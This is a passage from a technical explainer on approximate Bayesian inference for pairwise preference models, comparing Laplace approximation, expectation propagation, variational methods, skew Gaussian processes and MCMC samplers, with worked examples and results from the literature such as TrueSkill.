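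Katsevich also proved that the requirement that m be much larger than n² cannot be relaxed in general. The proof uses an idealised form of logistic regression with normally distributed features, and calculations for ordinary finite samples agreed with it. The result is relevant to preferences because a Bradley–Terry model with a linear utility is a logistic regression on the differences between the options' features.

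By this standard, many preference datasets are small. For 50 options and 200 comparisons, n/√m is about 3.5, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance can't exceed 1. Reducing the ratio to 0.1 would take 250,000 comparisons. But the effective number of unknowns can be smaller than 50, because a smooth kernel makes the utilities of similar options nearly equal under the prior.

Katsevich and Spokoiny (2025), in *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation*, make this precise by replacing n with an effective dimension between 1 and n. In suitable problems, this is roughly the number of directions in which the data outweigh the prior. Their bound multiplies the effective dimension by a measure of how far the log posterior is from quadratic. The analyst can trade one factor off against the other by choosing a matrix, and earlier bounds correspond to particular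 choices. Under mild smoothness conditions, the best choice in their worked example, which resembles medical imaging, gives a bound that does not grow with the number of unknowns.

More data improve the approximation only if they keep adding curvature. In the table, nine unanimous choices of A give a larger error than one, and the total variation distance grows towards about 0.15 as more choices of A are added. Each new choice of A is more predictable than the last and adds less precision, so the posterior stays skewed relative to its width. The 100 mixed choices constrain the difference from both sides, and the error almost disappears. The theorems of Kasprzak and colleagues assume a finite and unique maximum likelihood estimate. Unanimous choices give no finite estimate, and the estimate is unique only once the analyst has fixed the zero point of utility.

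An analyst whose model meets the conditions can compute the bounds in these theorems from the data, without knowing the true utilities. Suppose the analyst wants a region that contains the true utilities with probability 90%, and the bound on the total variation distance is 0.03. A region around the peak with probability 93% under the Gaussian is then large enough. Kasprzak and colleagues also bound the errors in the mean and covariance, since a small total variation distance does not guarantee that either error is small. A tiny probability placed very far away can shift a mean by any amount. The bounds require the largest third derivative, which can take a lot of computation to find when there are many unknowns.

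The error also depends on the region whose probability is being estimated. Skew moves probability from one side of the peak to the other, so much of its effect cancels in a region centred on the peak. *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation* (2022) gives a separate bound for such symmetric cases. After one choice with s² = 1, the interval within one standard deviation of the peak has probability 0.678, and the Gaussian gives 0.683. The error is more than three times as large for the event that B is better, which lies entirely on one side of the peak. Most questions in preference learning are one-sided in this way.

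### Putting the skew back

Since the main error is skew, and the third derivatives at the peak determine it, a correction needs no further search. Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023), in *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*, multiply the Gaussian by a factor that raises the density on one side of the peak and lowers it by the same proportion on the other:

2 Φ( (√(2π)/12) Σᵢⱼₗ Tᵢⱼₗ xᵢ xⱼ xₗ ).

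Here x is again the distance from the peak. For small x, the factor is close to 1 plus one sixth of the sum, which is the next term of the Taylor expansion. Φ lies between 0 and 1, so the density is never negative, as it could be if 1 plus that term were used directly. The total probability stays at 1 because the factor adds at one point what it removes at the mirror image. To draw a sample, one draws from the Gaussian, keeps the draw with a probability equal to half the factor, and otherwise reflects it through the peak.

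For one choice with s² = 1, the corrected density is

2 N(d; 0.506, 0.661) Φ( 0.0567 (d − 0.506)³ ).

Its mean is 0.563, compared with the exact 0.564, and it gives a probability of 0.667 for the next choice, which is correct to three decimals. With pairwise data, the sum reduces to one cubic term per comparison, because each comparison involves a single utility difference. This avoids computing all n³ terms, which would be slow for many options.

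With a fixed number of unknowns, the correction reduces the error from order 1/√m to order 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simulation with exponentially distributed data, the plain Laplace approximation needed about 470 observations to match the total variation distance that the skewed version reached with 20. Durante and colleagues then fitted a probit regression with three coefficients to data on 27 patients with Cushing's syndrome. The correction lowered the total variation distance from 0.19 to 0.11, and the average error in the predicted probabilities from 0.026 to 0.006. In a logistic regression with 135 coefficients and 333 patients, the average error in the posterior means fell from 0.43 to 0.14, but the average distance for single coefficients fell only from 0.145 to 0.104. Although the data are medical, these probit and logistic regressions have the same likelihoods as models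 of choices with a linear utility.

In *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions*, the same researchers, Pozza, Durante and Szabo (2024), give a later method that needs no third derivatives. It compares the true posterior density at a draw with the density at the draw's mirror image. It keeps the draw with a probability equal to the draw's share of the two densities' sum, and otherwise uses the mirror image. The unknown p(D) cancels from this share. The method works on any symmetric approximation, including the one from expectation propagation, and they prove that it improves accuracy at every sample size. It can't correct a badly chosen centre or width, because it only moves probability between mirror images.

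### Why software still uses it

The plain version is still the usual choice despite these corrections. Menn and colleagues describe Chu and Ghahramani's model as the basis of most methods for preferential Bayesian optimisation, in which a program searches for the option a person likes best by asking for comparisons. They also use its Laplace approximation.

Much of the Laplace approximation's appeal is its convenience. The log posterior has one peak, so the fit gives the same answer every time, without random draws or checks that a sampler has converged. After a new comparison, the program can restart Newton's method from the old peak, since the new one is usually close by. The same program can also use the gradient of the approximate marginal likelihood to set the hyperparameters.

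A Gaussian posterior also makes later calculations simple. Programs that choose comparisons score each candidate with an acquisition function computed from the posterior, and many of these functions have simple formulas when the posterior is Gaussian. Menn and colleagues also use the fact that the slope and curvature of a Gaussian process are jointly normal with its values. They use the Laplace approximation to compute how the person's utility changes around the current option and in which direction to move next. A skewed posterior would not give closed-form expressions for the slope.

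Computing the full covariance matrix is infeasible for a neural network with billions of weights, but developers can apply the approximation to the last layer alone.

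## Expectation propagation: a Gaussian fitted by matching moments

Both of the Laplace approximation's errors come from using only the peak of the posterior. Expectation propagation (EP) also produces a Gaussian, but takes its centre and spread from means and variances, which depend on the whole distribution. *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2001) introduced EP as a general method that applies far beyond preferences.

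Ideally, the Gaussian would have the same mean and covariance as the exact posterior. Computing these directly requires integrating over all the utilities at once, with a probit factor for every comparison. But the mean and variance have simple formulas if all the factors except one are Gaussian, so EP corrects one factor at a time.

### The loop

Write dₖ for the utility difference u(aₖ) − u(bₖ) in the k-th comparison. EP replaces the probit factor Φ(dₖ) with a Gaussian-shaped term

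tₖ(dₖ) = cₖ exp( ρₖdₖ − ½τₖdₖ² ).

Here τₖ is the precision that comparison k adds, and ρₖ is that precision multiplied by the term's centre. The constant cₖ matters only for the marginal likelihood. Every τₖ and ρₖ starts at zero, so the first approximation is the prior. The program then processes the comparisons in turn, with four steps for each.

1. Remove the old term. If the current Gaussian gives dₖ mean m and variance V, dividing by the old term leaves a Gaussian with variance v = 1/(1/V − τₖ) and mean μ = v(m/V − ρₖ). This is the *cavity distribution*, which contains the prior and all the other comparisons.
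2. Multiply the cavity distribution by the true factor, Φ(dₖ). The product is skewed, like the posterior in the running example.
3. Compute the mean and variance of the product. With z = μ/√(1 + v), they are m′ = μ + v r(z)/√(1 + v) and V′ = v − v² w(z)/(1 + v).
4. Choose the new term that gives dₖ this mean and variance, which means setting τₖ = 1/V′ − 1/v and ρₖ = m′/V′ − μ/v. Then update the Gaussian for all the utilities.

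The loop ends when a full pass changes nothing. Minka found that four or five passes are typically enough. Each term involves only one utility difference, so updating it takes about n² operations for n options, and a pass through m comparisons takes about mn².

The functions r and w are the ones from the MAP and Laplace calculations, r(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z) and w(z) = r(z)(z + r(z)). Substituting them into the last step gives

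τₖ = w(z) / (1 + v(1 − w(z))).

Since w is always between 0 and 1, every comparison adds positive precision. If v is close to zero, τₖ is close to w(μ), the precision the Laplace approximation would assign at that point. The two methods therefore differ most when the other comparisons leave dₖ very uncertain.

### One choice, then two

In the running example with s² = 1 and one choice of A, EP has only one factor to replace, so the cavity distribution is the prior and EP returns the exact posterior mean and variance, 0.564 and 0.682. It gives a probability of 0.668 that the person chooses A again, compared with the exact 0.667 and the Laplace approximation's 0.653.

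With two choices of A, the loop has something to do.

| Stage | Precision of first term | Precision of second term | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice processed | 0.467 | 0 | 0.564 | 0.682 |
| Second choice processed | 0.467 | 0.403 | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| First choice revisited | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.844 | 0.554 |
| Converged | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.846 | 0.554 |
| Exact posterior | – | – | 0.846 | 0.559 |

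On the first pass, EP fits the first term using only the prior, under which the probability of choosing A is one half. The second choice makes a positive d more likely, so the first choice becomes less surprising and should add less precision. The second pass makes this correction. Stopping after one pass gives an older method, *assumed-density filtering*, whose answer can depend on the order of the data.

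The converged variance is still slightly too small, because EP fits each factor against a Gaussian substitute for the other. The error hardly affects predictions. EP gives a probability of 0.751 for a third choice of A, and the exact value is 0.750.

Matching the mean and variance doesn't capture the posterior's skew. With s² = 25 and one choice, EP again returns the exact mean and variance, but its Gaussian gives a 10% probability that the person values B more, compared with 6% under the exact posterior and 21% under the Laplace approximation. EP gives a probability of 0.884 that the person chooses A next, while the exact probability is 0.911.

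Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, use this same prior and likelihood to illustrate the difference between the methods. They also give a reason to expect less skew in larger problems. They took a 767-dimensional Gaussian with a slight positive correlation between every pair of coordinates and kept only the region where all coordinates are positive. The density still peaked at the corner, where every coordinate is zero, but samples of any single coordinate followed a nearly Gaussian distribution centred well away from zero. Probit factors similarly downweight parts of the prior, but more gradually, so a Gaussian can fit each utility difference well even if the joint posterior is far from Gaussian.

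EP also works when the person never makes errors. The likelihood is then a step function, and the only change to the formulas is that √v replaces √(1 + v). Minka ran classification experiments with this likelihood. The Laplace approximation fails here because a step function has no curvature on either side of the jump.

### Variational inference and the opposite divergence

Matching the mean and covariance is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior p to the Gaussian q,

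KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(f) log( p(f)/q(f) ) df.

This divergence, KL(p‖q), is large if q gives little probability to a region where p has a lot, so minimising it spreads q over all of p. Variational inference instead minimises KL(q‖p), which is large if q gives probability to a region where p has almost none, so the fitted Gaussian tends to be too narrow. It uses the reversed divergence because KL(q‖p) requires averages only over the Gaussian. EP also avoids averaging over p, by minimising KL(p‖q) for one factor at a time, so it only approximates the best overall match.

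The simplest variational methods also assume that some of the unknowns are independent of each other, which is called a mean-field approximation. For example, one of the three algorithms in *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (Aliverti, 2025) treats the person's noisy utility difference at each choice as an extra unknown and assumes that it is independent of the true utilities. In the running example, this approximation has the same centre as the MAP estimate, and every choice adds a precision of exactly 1, however predictable the choice was.

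| Method, after one choice of A | Mean and variance, s² = 1 | Mean and variance, s² = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.564, 0.682 | 3.91, 9.70 |
| EP | 0.564, 0.682 | 3.91, 9.70 |
| Best Gaussian under KL(q‖p) | 0.563, 0.676 | 3.90, 6.6 |
| Laplace | 0.506, 0.661 | 1.85, 5.47 |
| Mean-field | 0.506, 0.500 | 1.85, 0.96 |

The Gaussian variational method finds nearly the right centre, but with the wide prior its variance is a third too small. The fitted Gaussian avoids the region below zero, where the posterior has almost no probability, and because it is symmetric, it also misses part of the right tail. The mean-field variance is a tenth of the exact one. *On Expectation Propagation and the Probabilistic Editor in some simple mixture problems* (2026) examines the same weakness in mixture models, where variational Bayes finds the right mean as data accumulate but not the right variance.

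Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, plotted a two-dimensional example with one observation of each class. The divergence was 0.118 for EP, which matches the best possible Gaussian to three decimals, 0.161 for the Gaussian variational method, and 0.557 for the Laplace approximation.

Variational inference has the compensating advantage that a program can check its progress, because each step should raise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, whereas EP has no comparable quantity that its steps increase.

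Aliverti mainly studies ordered answers, such as levels of agreement on a questionnaire. The likelihood of each answer is a difference between two values of Φ, and the EP updates still have closed forms. The same formulas would apply to comparisons in which people say whether they prefer A slightly or strongly.

### EP's marginal likelihood

Once the loop has converged, replacing the probit factors with their terms gives an estimate of the marginal likelihood:

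p(D) ≈ ∫ N(f; 0, K) ∏ₖ tₖ(dₖ) df.

This Gaussian integral has a closed form. EP sets each constant cₖ so that the term and the true factor have the same average under the cavity distribution. For a probit factor, that average is Φ(z).

For a single choice, the estimate is exactly ½ for every prior variance, so it does not falsely favour a small s² as the Laplace approximation does. For two choices of A with s² = 1, the exact value is 1/3, EP gives 0.3327 and the Laplace approximation gives 0.329. EP's estimate is not a bound, so it can be too high or too low, but Nickisch and Rasmussen found it very accurate in their classification experiments. An analyst can also use the estimate's gradient to set the length-scale and other hyperparameters.

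### Convergence

Minka proves that if the likelihood factors are bounded, the loop has at least one fixed point, a set of terms that another pass would leave unchanged. Probit factors are bounded because they never exceed 1. But there may be several fixed points, and the loop may not reach any of them from a bad starting point. For Gaussian process classification with a probit likelihood, Kuss and Rasmussen conjecture that the loop always converges. They never saw it fail, nor did Nickisch and Rasmussen three years later, but neither pair had a proof.

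EP can fail on apparently easy problems when it updates all the terms at once instead of in turn. *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit* (Dehaene and Barthelmé, 2015) gives an example with a Gaussian prior and five identical factors, each the product of a logistic curve and its mirror image. In preference learning, such a factor is the logit likelihood of one choice of A over B and one of B over A, so the example amounts to ten evenly split choices, with a prior variance of 25 in the units of the logit model. The posterior has a single peak and looks almost Gaussian, but from some starting points a simplified parallel version of EP settled into a cycle between two Gaussians that were both completely wrong.

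This happens because the update overshoots. Far from the peak, each log factor is steep but nearly straight, so the update moves in the right direction but lands too far past the peak. The usual remedy is *damping*, which moves each τₖ and ρₖ only part of the way, perhaps half, from its old value to the new one. This changes the path but not the fixed points. *A roadmap to research on EP*, Minka's index of the literature, traces damping to a 2002 paper on modelling text.

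The index also lists a double-loop method from Heskes and Zoeter (2002), *Expectation propagation for approximate inference in dynamic Bayesian networks*. EP's fixed points are the stationary points of an energy function, and this method minimises that function directly, with one optimisation nested inside another. Methods with guaranteed convergence are much slower than the plain loop, so they are mainly useful when damping fails. Minka advises first reconsidering the type of approximating distribution, here a Gaussian, because in practice EP failed when that type was a poor match for the exact posterior.

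Expectation propagation can also become unstable when the moments have no closed form and must be estimated from random samples. The logit model does not need sampling, because each update requires only one-dimensional integrals, which a computer can evaluate accurately. More complicated models may need it, and *Fearless Stochasticity in Expectation Propagation* (2024) explains that the ordinary updates are not robust to the resulting noise. It proposes two variants that remain stable even with a single sample per update.

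### Behaviour with large data

As comparisons accumulate, the cavity variance v shrinks. Dehaene and Barthelmé prove that each term then approaches the second-order Taylor expansion of its log factor, so a pass of parallel EP becomes a step of Newton's method. EP and the Laplace approximation then give the same Gaussian, and its total variation distance from the exact posterior shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m.

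The proof covers probit and logit models with a linear utility, provided that the features are bounded and varied enough to identify every weight. It doesn't cover a Gaussian process whose number of unknown utilities grows with the data. It also can't show that EP is better than the Laplace approximation, because it shows that the two converge. Dehaene and Barthelmé expect EP to be more accurate because of experimental results, and it is more accurate in the running example.

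Birlutiu and Heskes, in *Expectation Propagation for Rating Players in Sports Competitions*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 38,538 professional tennis matches between 1995 and 2006. They rated the players at the end of each year and predicted the next year's results. EP and the Laplace approximation predicted different winners in only 0.2% of matches, and their accuracy did not differ significantly.

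Repeated passes made a clearer difference. EP and assumed-density filtering predicted different winners in 4,297 matches, and EP was right in 2,395 of them. This raised overall accuracy from 60.7% to 62.3%. Tracking correlations between players' strengths also helped, but less. All the versions were overconfident because the model kept each player's strength fixed from year to year. Adding noise to the strengths corrected most of the overconfidence, which a better approximation to the same posterior could not have done.

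### Preference learning as classification

Most research on EP with Gaussian processes concerns binary classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. *Collaborative Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* (Houlsby et al., 2012) showed that preference learning is a special case of this problem. The difference in utility, g(a, b) = u(a) − u(b), is a function on pairs of options, and the person chooses a over b with probability Φ(g(a, b)). This is the probit classification model, with the pair as the input and the person's choice as the label.

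Since g consists of utility differences, its prior is again a Gaussian process. The covariance is the *preference kernel*:

k_pref((a, b), (c, e)) = k(a, c) + k(b, e) − k(a, e) − k(b, c).

If k is the linear kernel, this reduces to the inner product of a − b and c − e, so the classifier works on differences between features. The kernel also makes the answers consistent, because reversing a pair changes the sign of g, and g(a, b) + g(b, c) always equals g(a, c). An arbitrary kernel on pairs would not guarantee either property, so the classifier could predict that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

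An analyst can therefore give this kernel to standard classification software and run EP without deriving anything new. Findings about classification also apply to preferences, including Nickisch and Rasmussen's conclusion, based on comparisons with long MCMC runs, that EP is almost always the best choice unless computing time is very short. Their accuracy figures apply less directly, because comparisons that share options are correlated in a way that ordinary classification data may not be.

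The conversion can take more computing time. Standard classification code works with one unknown per distinct pair, whereas Chu and Ghahramani's formulation has one per option. With 50 options and 200 distinct pairs, the matrix has 200 rows instead of 50, and operations whose running time grows with the cube of the matrix's size take 64 times as long.

### Learning from many people

The simpler likelihood let Houlsby and colleagues model many people at once. Each person's function g is a weighted sum of shared functions, with a separate set of weights for each person. Each shared function has a Gaussian process prior with the preference kernel. For films, one shared function might describe a taste for comedies and another a taste for old films. If the data include features of the people, such as age, a second Gaussian process can give similar people similar weights.

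Multiplying unknown weights by unknown functions makes the posterior harder to approximate. EP performed badly on the factor that links the weights and functions, so the method uses the variational divergence for that factor and EP for the rest. It also approximates the large covariance matrices using about 25 representative points to save time.

They tested the model on simulated data and four real datasets, with 100 users and 15 to 30 training comparisons for each. One rival method, by Birlutiu and colleagues, learns a common prior for everyone's utility function. Another, by Bonilla and colleagues, uses a single function of the features of both options and people. The average percentages of wrongly predicted preferences were as follows.

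| Dataset | Shared functions | Shared functions with user features | Common prior | Single function | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 18.0 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 22.6 |
| Sushi | 16.3 | 17.1 | 16.0 | 26.6 | 18.7 |
| Films | 16.6 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 30.2 | 21.7 |
| UK election | 12.3 | 19.9 | 7.7 | 40.1 | 30.0 |
| Heavy metals | 15.3 | 15.9 | 15.3 | 25.4 | 18.1 |

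Sharing functions gave a lower error than separate models on every dataset. The common prior did about as well, except on the election data, where it did clearly better. However, it took 1.7 to 6 times as long to train. User features helped only in the simulation, where the data came from a model that used them. In the real data, people with similar features did not seem to have similar preferences.

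With up to 1,000 users and 13 to 15 randomly chosen comparisons per user, errors were still lower with shared functions (15% to 20%) than with separate models (20% to 34%). The paper also proposes an information-gain rule for choosing comparisons, which reduced the errors further.

These results support pooling data across people, but they don't test EP, because Houlsby and colleagues used EP for the rival methods too, to make the comparison fair. Two of the datasets also contain no individual choices, since they come from vote totals and from metal concentrations in Swiss soil.

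### TrueSkill

EP's best-known use with comparisons is TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating video game players and matching them with suitable opponents (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2007). A player's skill corresponds to an option's utility, and winning a game to being chosen. TrueSkill models each player's performance in a game as their skill plus normal noise, so the probability of winning a two-player game is the probit likelihood.

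The model also handles teams and draws. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and a draw occurs when two teams' performances differ by less than a set margin. A game with several teams gives several linked comparisons, so EP repeats its updates until they converge. The system processes each game only once. The Gaussian after one game becomes the prior for the next, with a little variance added because skills change.

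Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo, the rating system used in chess, on thousands of games from the test release of Halo 2. TrueSkill predicted the order of finish slightly better in three of the four types of game. In two-player games, its error rate was 32.4%, against 33.2% for Elo. They also tested each system on the 20% of games that the other rated most evenly matched. For two-player games, TrueSkill's error rate on this test was 30.8% and Elo's was 40.6%.

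The deployed version processed hundreds of thousands of games a day on Xbox Live. It displayed a player's mean skill minus three standard deviations. New players started with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, so their displayed skill was zero. They couldn't reach the top of the rankings through a few lucky wins.

With one-pass updating, later games never correct earlier ratings. If a newcomer beats a strong player and later turns out to be a champion, the strong player's rating should recover some of what it lost. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) extended the system to pass information backwards as well as forwards in time, and used it to estimate the skills of chess players over the game's history.

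## The exact posterior and how to sample from it

EP's Gaussian can't represent the posterior's skew, but the exact posterior can be used instead. With a Gaussian process prior and a probit likelihood, it belongs to a known family of skewed distributions. *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals* (Durante, 2018) proved this for models with a fixed list of weights, such as a linear utility. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) extended the result to unknown functions, and *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2021) extended it to pairwise comparisons. The posterior over functions is called a skew Gaussian process (SkewGP).

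### The unified skew-normal distribution

Let W be a matrix with one row per comparison. Each row has 1 in the column of the chosen option, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 elsewhere, so Wf is the list of m utility differences. The person acts on the noisy differences y = Wf + ε, where the entries of ε are independent standard normal variables, and picks aₖ over bₖ exactly when yₖ is positive.

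Before any data, f and y are jointly normal. The covariance of f is K, the covariance between f and y is KWᵀ, and the covariance of y is Γ = WKWᵀ + I. The choices show that every entry of y is positive, and nothing more. The posterior is therefore the distribution of f given that y > 0, and Bayes' rule gives

p(f | D) = N(f; 0, K) Φₘ(Wf; I) / Φₘ(0; Γ).

Here Φₘ(a; M) is the probability that m jointly normal variables with mean zero and covariance M all lie below the corresponding entries of a. Since the noise is independent, Φₘ(Wf; I) is the product of the m probit factors. The denominator is the marginal likelihood, which is the prior probability that all m noisy differences are positive.

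Conditioning one normal vector on another exceeding some cut-offs always gives a *unified skew-normal* distribution, and this completes the proof. The general density is

p(z) = N(z; ξ, Ω) Φₘ( γ + ΔᵀΩ⁻¹(z − ξ); Γ − ΔᵀΩ⁻¹Δ ) / Φₘ(γ; Γ).

| Parameter | Role | Value after m comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | Centre of the underlying Gaussian | 0, the prior mean |
| Ω | Covariance of the underlying Gaussian | K |
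| Δ | Covariance between z and the hidden variables, which sets the direction and strength of the skew | KWᵀ |
| γ | Position of the cut-offs; large positive values remove the skew | 0 |
| Γ | Covariance of the hidden variables | WKWᵀ + I |

Here Δ contains covariances, which makes the formula shorter; Durante rescales it, as do Benavoli and colleagues. If Δ is zero, the density is Gaussian. ξ and Ω keep their prior values however many comparisons the person makes, so they are not the posterior mean and covariance, despite their positions in the formula.

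A new option adds one more entry to f, and this entry is also jointly normal with y. The utilities of any finite set of options, old or new, therefore have a unified skew-normal posterior, which is the definition of a SkewGP. New comparisons only add entries to y, so a SkewGP prior gives a SkewGP posterior. This posterior can then be the prior for later comparisons, without the errors that one-pass methods such as TrueSkill introduce. But it doesn't compress the data, because it has one hidden variable for every comparison.

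The same argument works for other data that depend on normal variables. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2020) applies it to data that combine comparisons with numerical measurements. *Bayesian conjugacy in probit, tobit, multinomial probit and extensions* (2022) covers models that include choices from larger menus. The argument fails for the logit likelihood, because Gumbel noise is not normal.

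In the running example, the posterior is the simplest skewed member of the family. With prior variance s², its density is (2/s) φ(d/s) Φ(d). Its skewness, the average cubed distance from the mean in units of the standard deviation, is 0.14 for s² = 1 and 0.85 for s² = 25. With a single hidden variable and a cut-off at zero, the skewness can't reach 1. More comparisons can produce a stronger skew. Benavoli and colleagues found a skewness of −1.3 in an example that began with only seven comparisons.

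### Why an exact formula still needs sampling

Means, intervals and predictions all depend on normal probabilities with one dimension per comparison. The probability of the next choice, for example, is the prior probability of all m + 1 choices divided by the prior probability of the first m. In the running example with s² = 1, three choices of A in a row have prior probability 1/4 and two have 1/3, so the probability of a third A after the first two is 3/4. Most normal probabilities in more than three dimensions have no such simple value.

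Durante's formula for the posterior mean requires m + 1 of these probabilities. For 200 comparisons, these are one integral in 200 dimensions and 200 integrals in 199 dimensions. Benavoli and colleagues call the posterior "semi-analytical" for this reason, and note that the standard numerical methods can handle only a few hundred observations. EP can also estimate normal probabilities quickly, but Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig (2019), in *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints*, cite reported cases where its estimates were far off.

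Drawing random samples from the posterior avoids computing a separate integral for each question about it. The average of the draws estimates the mean, their percentiles give an interval, and the share of draws in which u(A) exceeds u(B) estimates the probability that the person values A more.

### A Gaussian part and a truncated part

If an analyst could observe the noisy differences y directly, learning the utilities would be ordinary Gaussian process regression. The posterior for f given y would be Gaussian, with a mean proportional to y and a covariance that does not depend on y. To sample from the SkewGP, a program can therefore draw y first and then f:

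f = KWᵀΓ⁻¹y + U, with U ~ N(0, K − KWᵀΓ⁻¹WK).

Here y follows a *truncated Gaussian*, N(0, Γ) restricted to positive values, and is the source of all the skew. U is an independent Gaussian draw and is easy to generate.

In the running example with s² = 1, this becomes d = y/2 + U, where U has variance ½ and y is the positive half of a normal distribution with variance 2. The mean of y is 2/√π ≈ 1.128, and halving it gives the same posterior mean as before, 0.564. The variance of y/2 is 0.182, and adding the variance of U gives the exact posterior variance, 0.682. The mean-field approximation gave 0.5 because it includes the variance of U but not the variance of y/2.

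The split also saves computation when a program evaluates many new options. If kₓ is the list of prior covariances between the utility of a new option x and those of the options in the data, a draw of u(x) is kₓᵀWᵀΓ⁻¹y plus fresh Gaussian noise. The distribution of y doesn't involve x, so the program can store its draws of y and reuse them for every new option. Benavoli and colleagues rely on this when they score 5,000 candidates with 2,000 draws each. They also fix the random seed so that differences in sampling noise don't determine which candidate scores highest.

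*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) derives an exact formula for one acquisition function but leaves the SkewGP version to future work.

### Linear elliptical slice sampling

Drawing y is the hard step. One could draw from N(0, Γ) and discard any draw with a negative entry, but with 20 unrelated comparisons this would keep only about one draw in a million. Durante uses a more efficient rejection method that still gives independent draws, but it is practical only for up to a few hundred observations.

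Gessner and colleagues introduced *linear elliptical slice sampling*, which never rejects a draw. It starts from a list y₀ of positive numbers and repeats four steps.

1. Draw a list ν from N(0, Γ), without any restriction on the signs.
2. Form the ellipse y(θ) = y₀ cos θ + ν sin θ, which passes through y₀ at θ = 0 and through ν at θ = 90°.
3. Calculate the angles at which each entry of y(θ) changes sign, and from these the part of the ellipse where all entries are positive.
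4. Pick an angle uniformly from that part. The corresponding point is the new draw and becomes the next y₀.

Take two choices of A in the running example, with y₀ = (1.5, 0.5) and ν = (−1.0, 0.8). The first entry of y(θ) is positive between −123.7° and 56.3°, and the second between −32.0° and 148.0°, so both are positive between −32.0° and 56.3°. If the program picks 30°, the new draw of y is about (0.80, 0.83). With s² = 1 and two comparisons, d is the sum of the entries divided by 3, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/3, so this draw gives d of about 0.54 plus noise.

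Choosing the angle uniformly is correct because of a symmetry of the Gaussian. If y₀ and ν are independent draws from N(0, Γ), then for any θ, so are y(θ) and the point 90° further round the ellipse. No angle is more probable than another, so the program only has to exclude the angles that break a constraint.

When the prior mean is zero, each comparison allows half of the ellipse. Every half contains y₀, so the halves overlap in a single arc. A prior mean that favours some options moves the cut-offs away from zero, and the allowed region can then consist of several arcs. Older software took time proportional to m² in the worst case to find them. Wu and Gardner (2024), in *A Fast, Robust Elliptical Slice Sampling Implementation*, reduced this to m log m by sorting the angles, and their version can run thousands of chains in parallel on a graphics processor.

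Finding a starting point is trivial in the probit model, since any list of positive numbers will do. The error-free model has no noise, so its posterior is the Gaussian prior on f itself, truncated to the utilities that satisfy every choice. If two answers contradict each other, no such utilities exist. Benavoli and Azzimonti drew 60,000 samples from a posterior of this kind for the error-free version of their temperature example.

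Each draw from this rejection-free method depends on the one before. The method is therefore a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), as Gessner and colleagues state, although Benavoli and colleagues write that it avoids computationally demanding MCMC. In one test, Wu and Gardner discarded the first 500 steps of each chain and then kept every tenth step. Rounding errors can also push a draw just outside the allowed region when the chain stays close to a boundary, which tends to happen after a surprising choice. Wu and Gardner trim the ends of each arc slightly and repeat the old point if the new one still breaks a constraint. On a deliberately difficult problem, this happened 8 times in 2 million steps.

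### General samplers

Other MCMC methods don't need the SkewGP theorem, and several of them also work with the logit likelihood.

*Gibbs sampling* updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. Albert and Chib (1993) introduced a version for the probit model that alternates between y and f. Given f, the entries of y are independent, so the sampler draws each from a one-dimensional truncated normal distribution. Given y, it draws f from the Gaussian regression posterior. Neither step requires tuning, but successive draws are correlated because each f stays close to the y that produced it and the next y stays close to that f.

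The running example shows how much this slows the sampler down. After one choice of A with s² = 1, the correlation between successive draws of d is 0.27. With s² = 25 it is 0.90, and it then takes at least 19 draws to estimate the mean as precisely as one independent draw would. Linear elliptical slice sampling has correlations of 0.13 and 0.43 in these two cases, because its chain does not include f. Its advantage may be smaller with many comparisons, since each extra constraint can shorten the allowed arc. Durante notes that Gibbs methods of this kind mix especially badly on unbalanced data, where nearly all the answers are the same.

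*Pólya–Gamma augmentation* (Polson and colleagues, 2013) brings Gibbs sampling to the logit model. It uses the identity

1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = ½ ∫ exp( d/2 − ωd²/2 ) p(ω) dω,

where p(ω) is the density of a Pólya–Gamma variable, which is always positive. For a fixed ω, the factor has the same Gaussian shape as an EP term, with precision ω. The program alternates between drawing one ω for each comparison and drawing f from the resulting Gaussian. The average ω is 0.25 when the current utilities are equal and 0.12 when they differ by 4, so predictable choices again add less precision. The precisions change at every step, so the program has to factorise a new n × n matrix each time, whereas the probit version can reuse one factorisation throughout.

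General *elliptical slice sampling* (Murray and colleagues, 2010) draws the ellipse through the utilities f instead of y. It works with any likelihood, so it can't calculate the allowed arc in advance. Instead, it sets a random threshold below the current likelihood and tries angles, narrowing the range after each failure, until it finds a point above the threshold. Each attempt requires evaluating the likelihood of all m comparisons.

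*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* uses the slope of the log posterior. The program gives the current point a random push and simulates its motion as if it were a ball rolling over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. The end of the path can be far from the start and still be likely to be accepted. The *no-U-turn sampler* (NUTS) stops the path when it begins to double back. These methods work with almost any smooth model, but each draw takes many slope calculations. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the slowest of the five methods that Benavoli and colleagues timed.

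### Convergence and sampling error

A chain that has not run long enough can give wrong answers without visible signs of failure. The usual check is to start several chains from different points and compare them. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the differences between the chains' averages with the spread within each chain, and approaches 1 as the chains converge.

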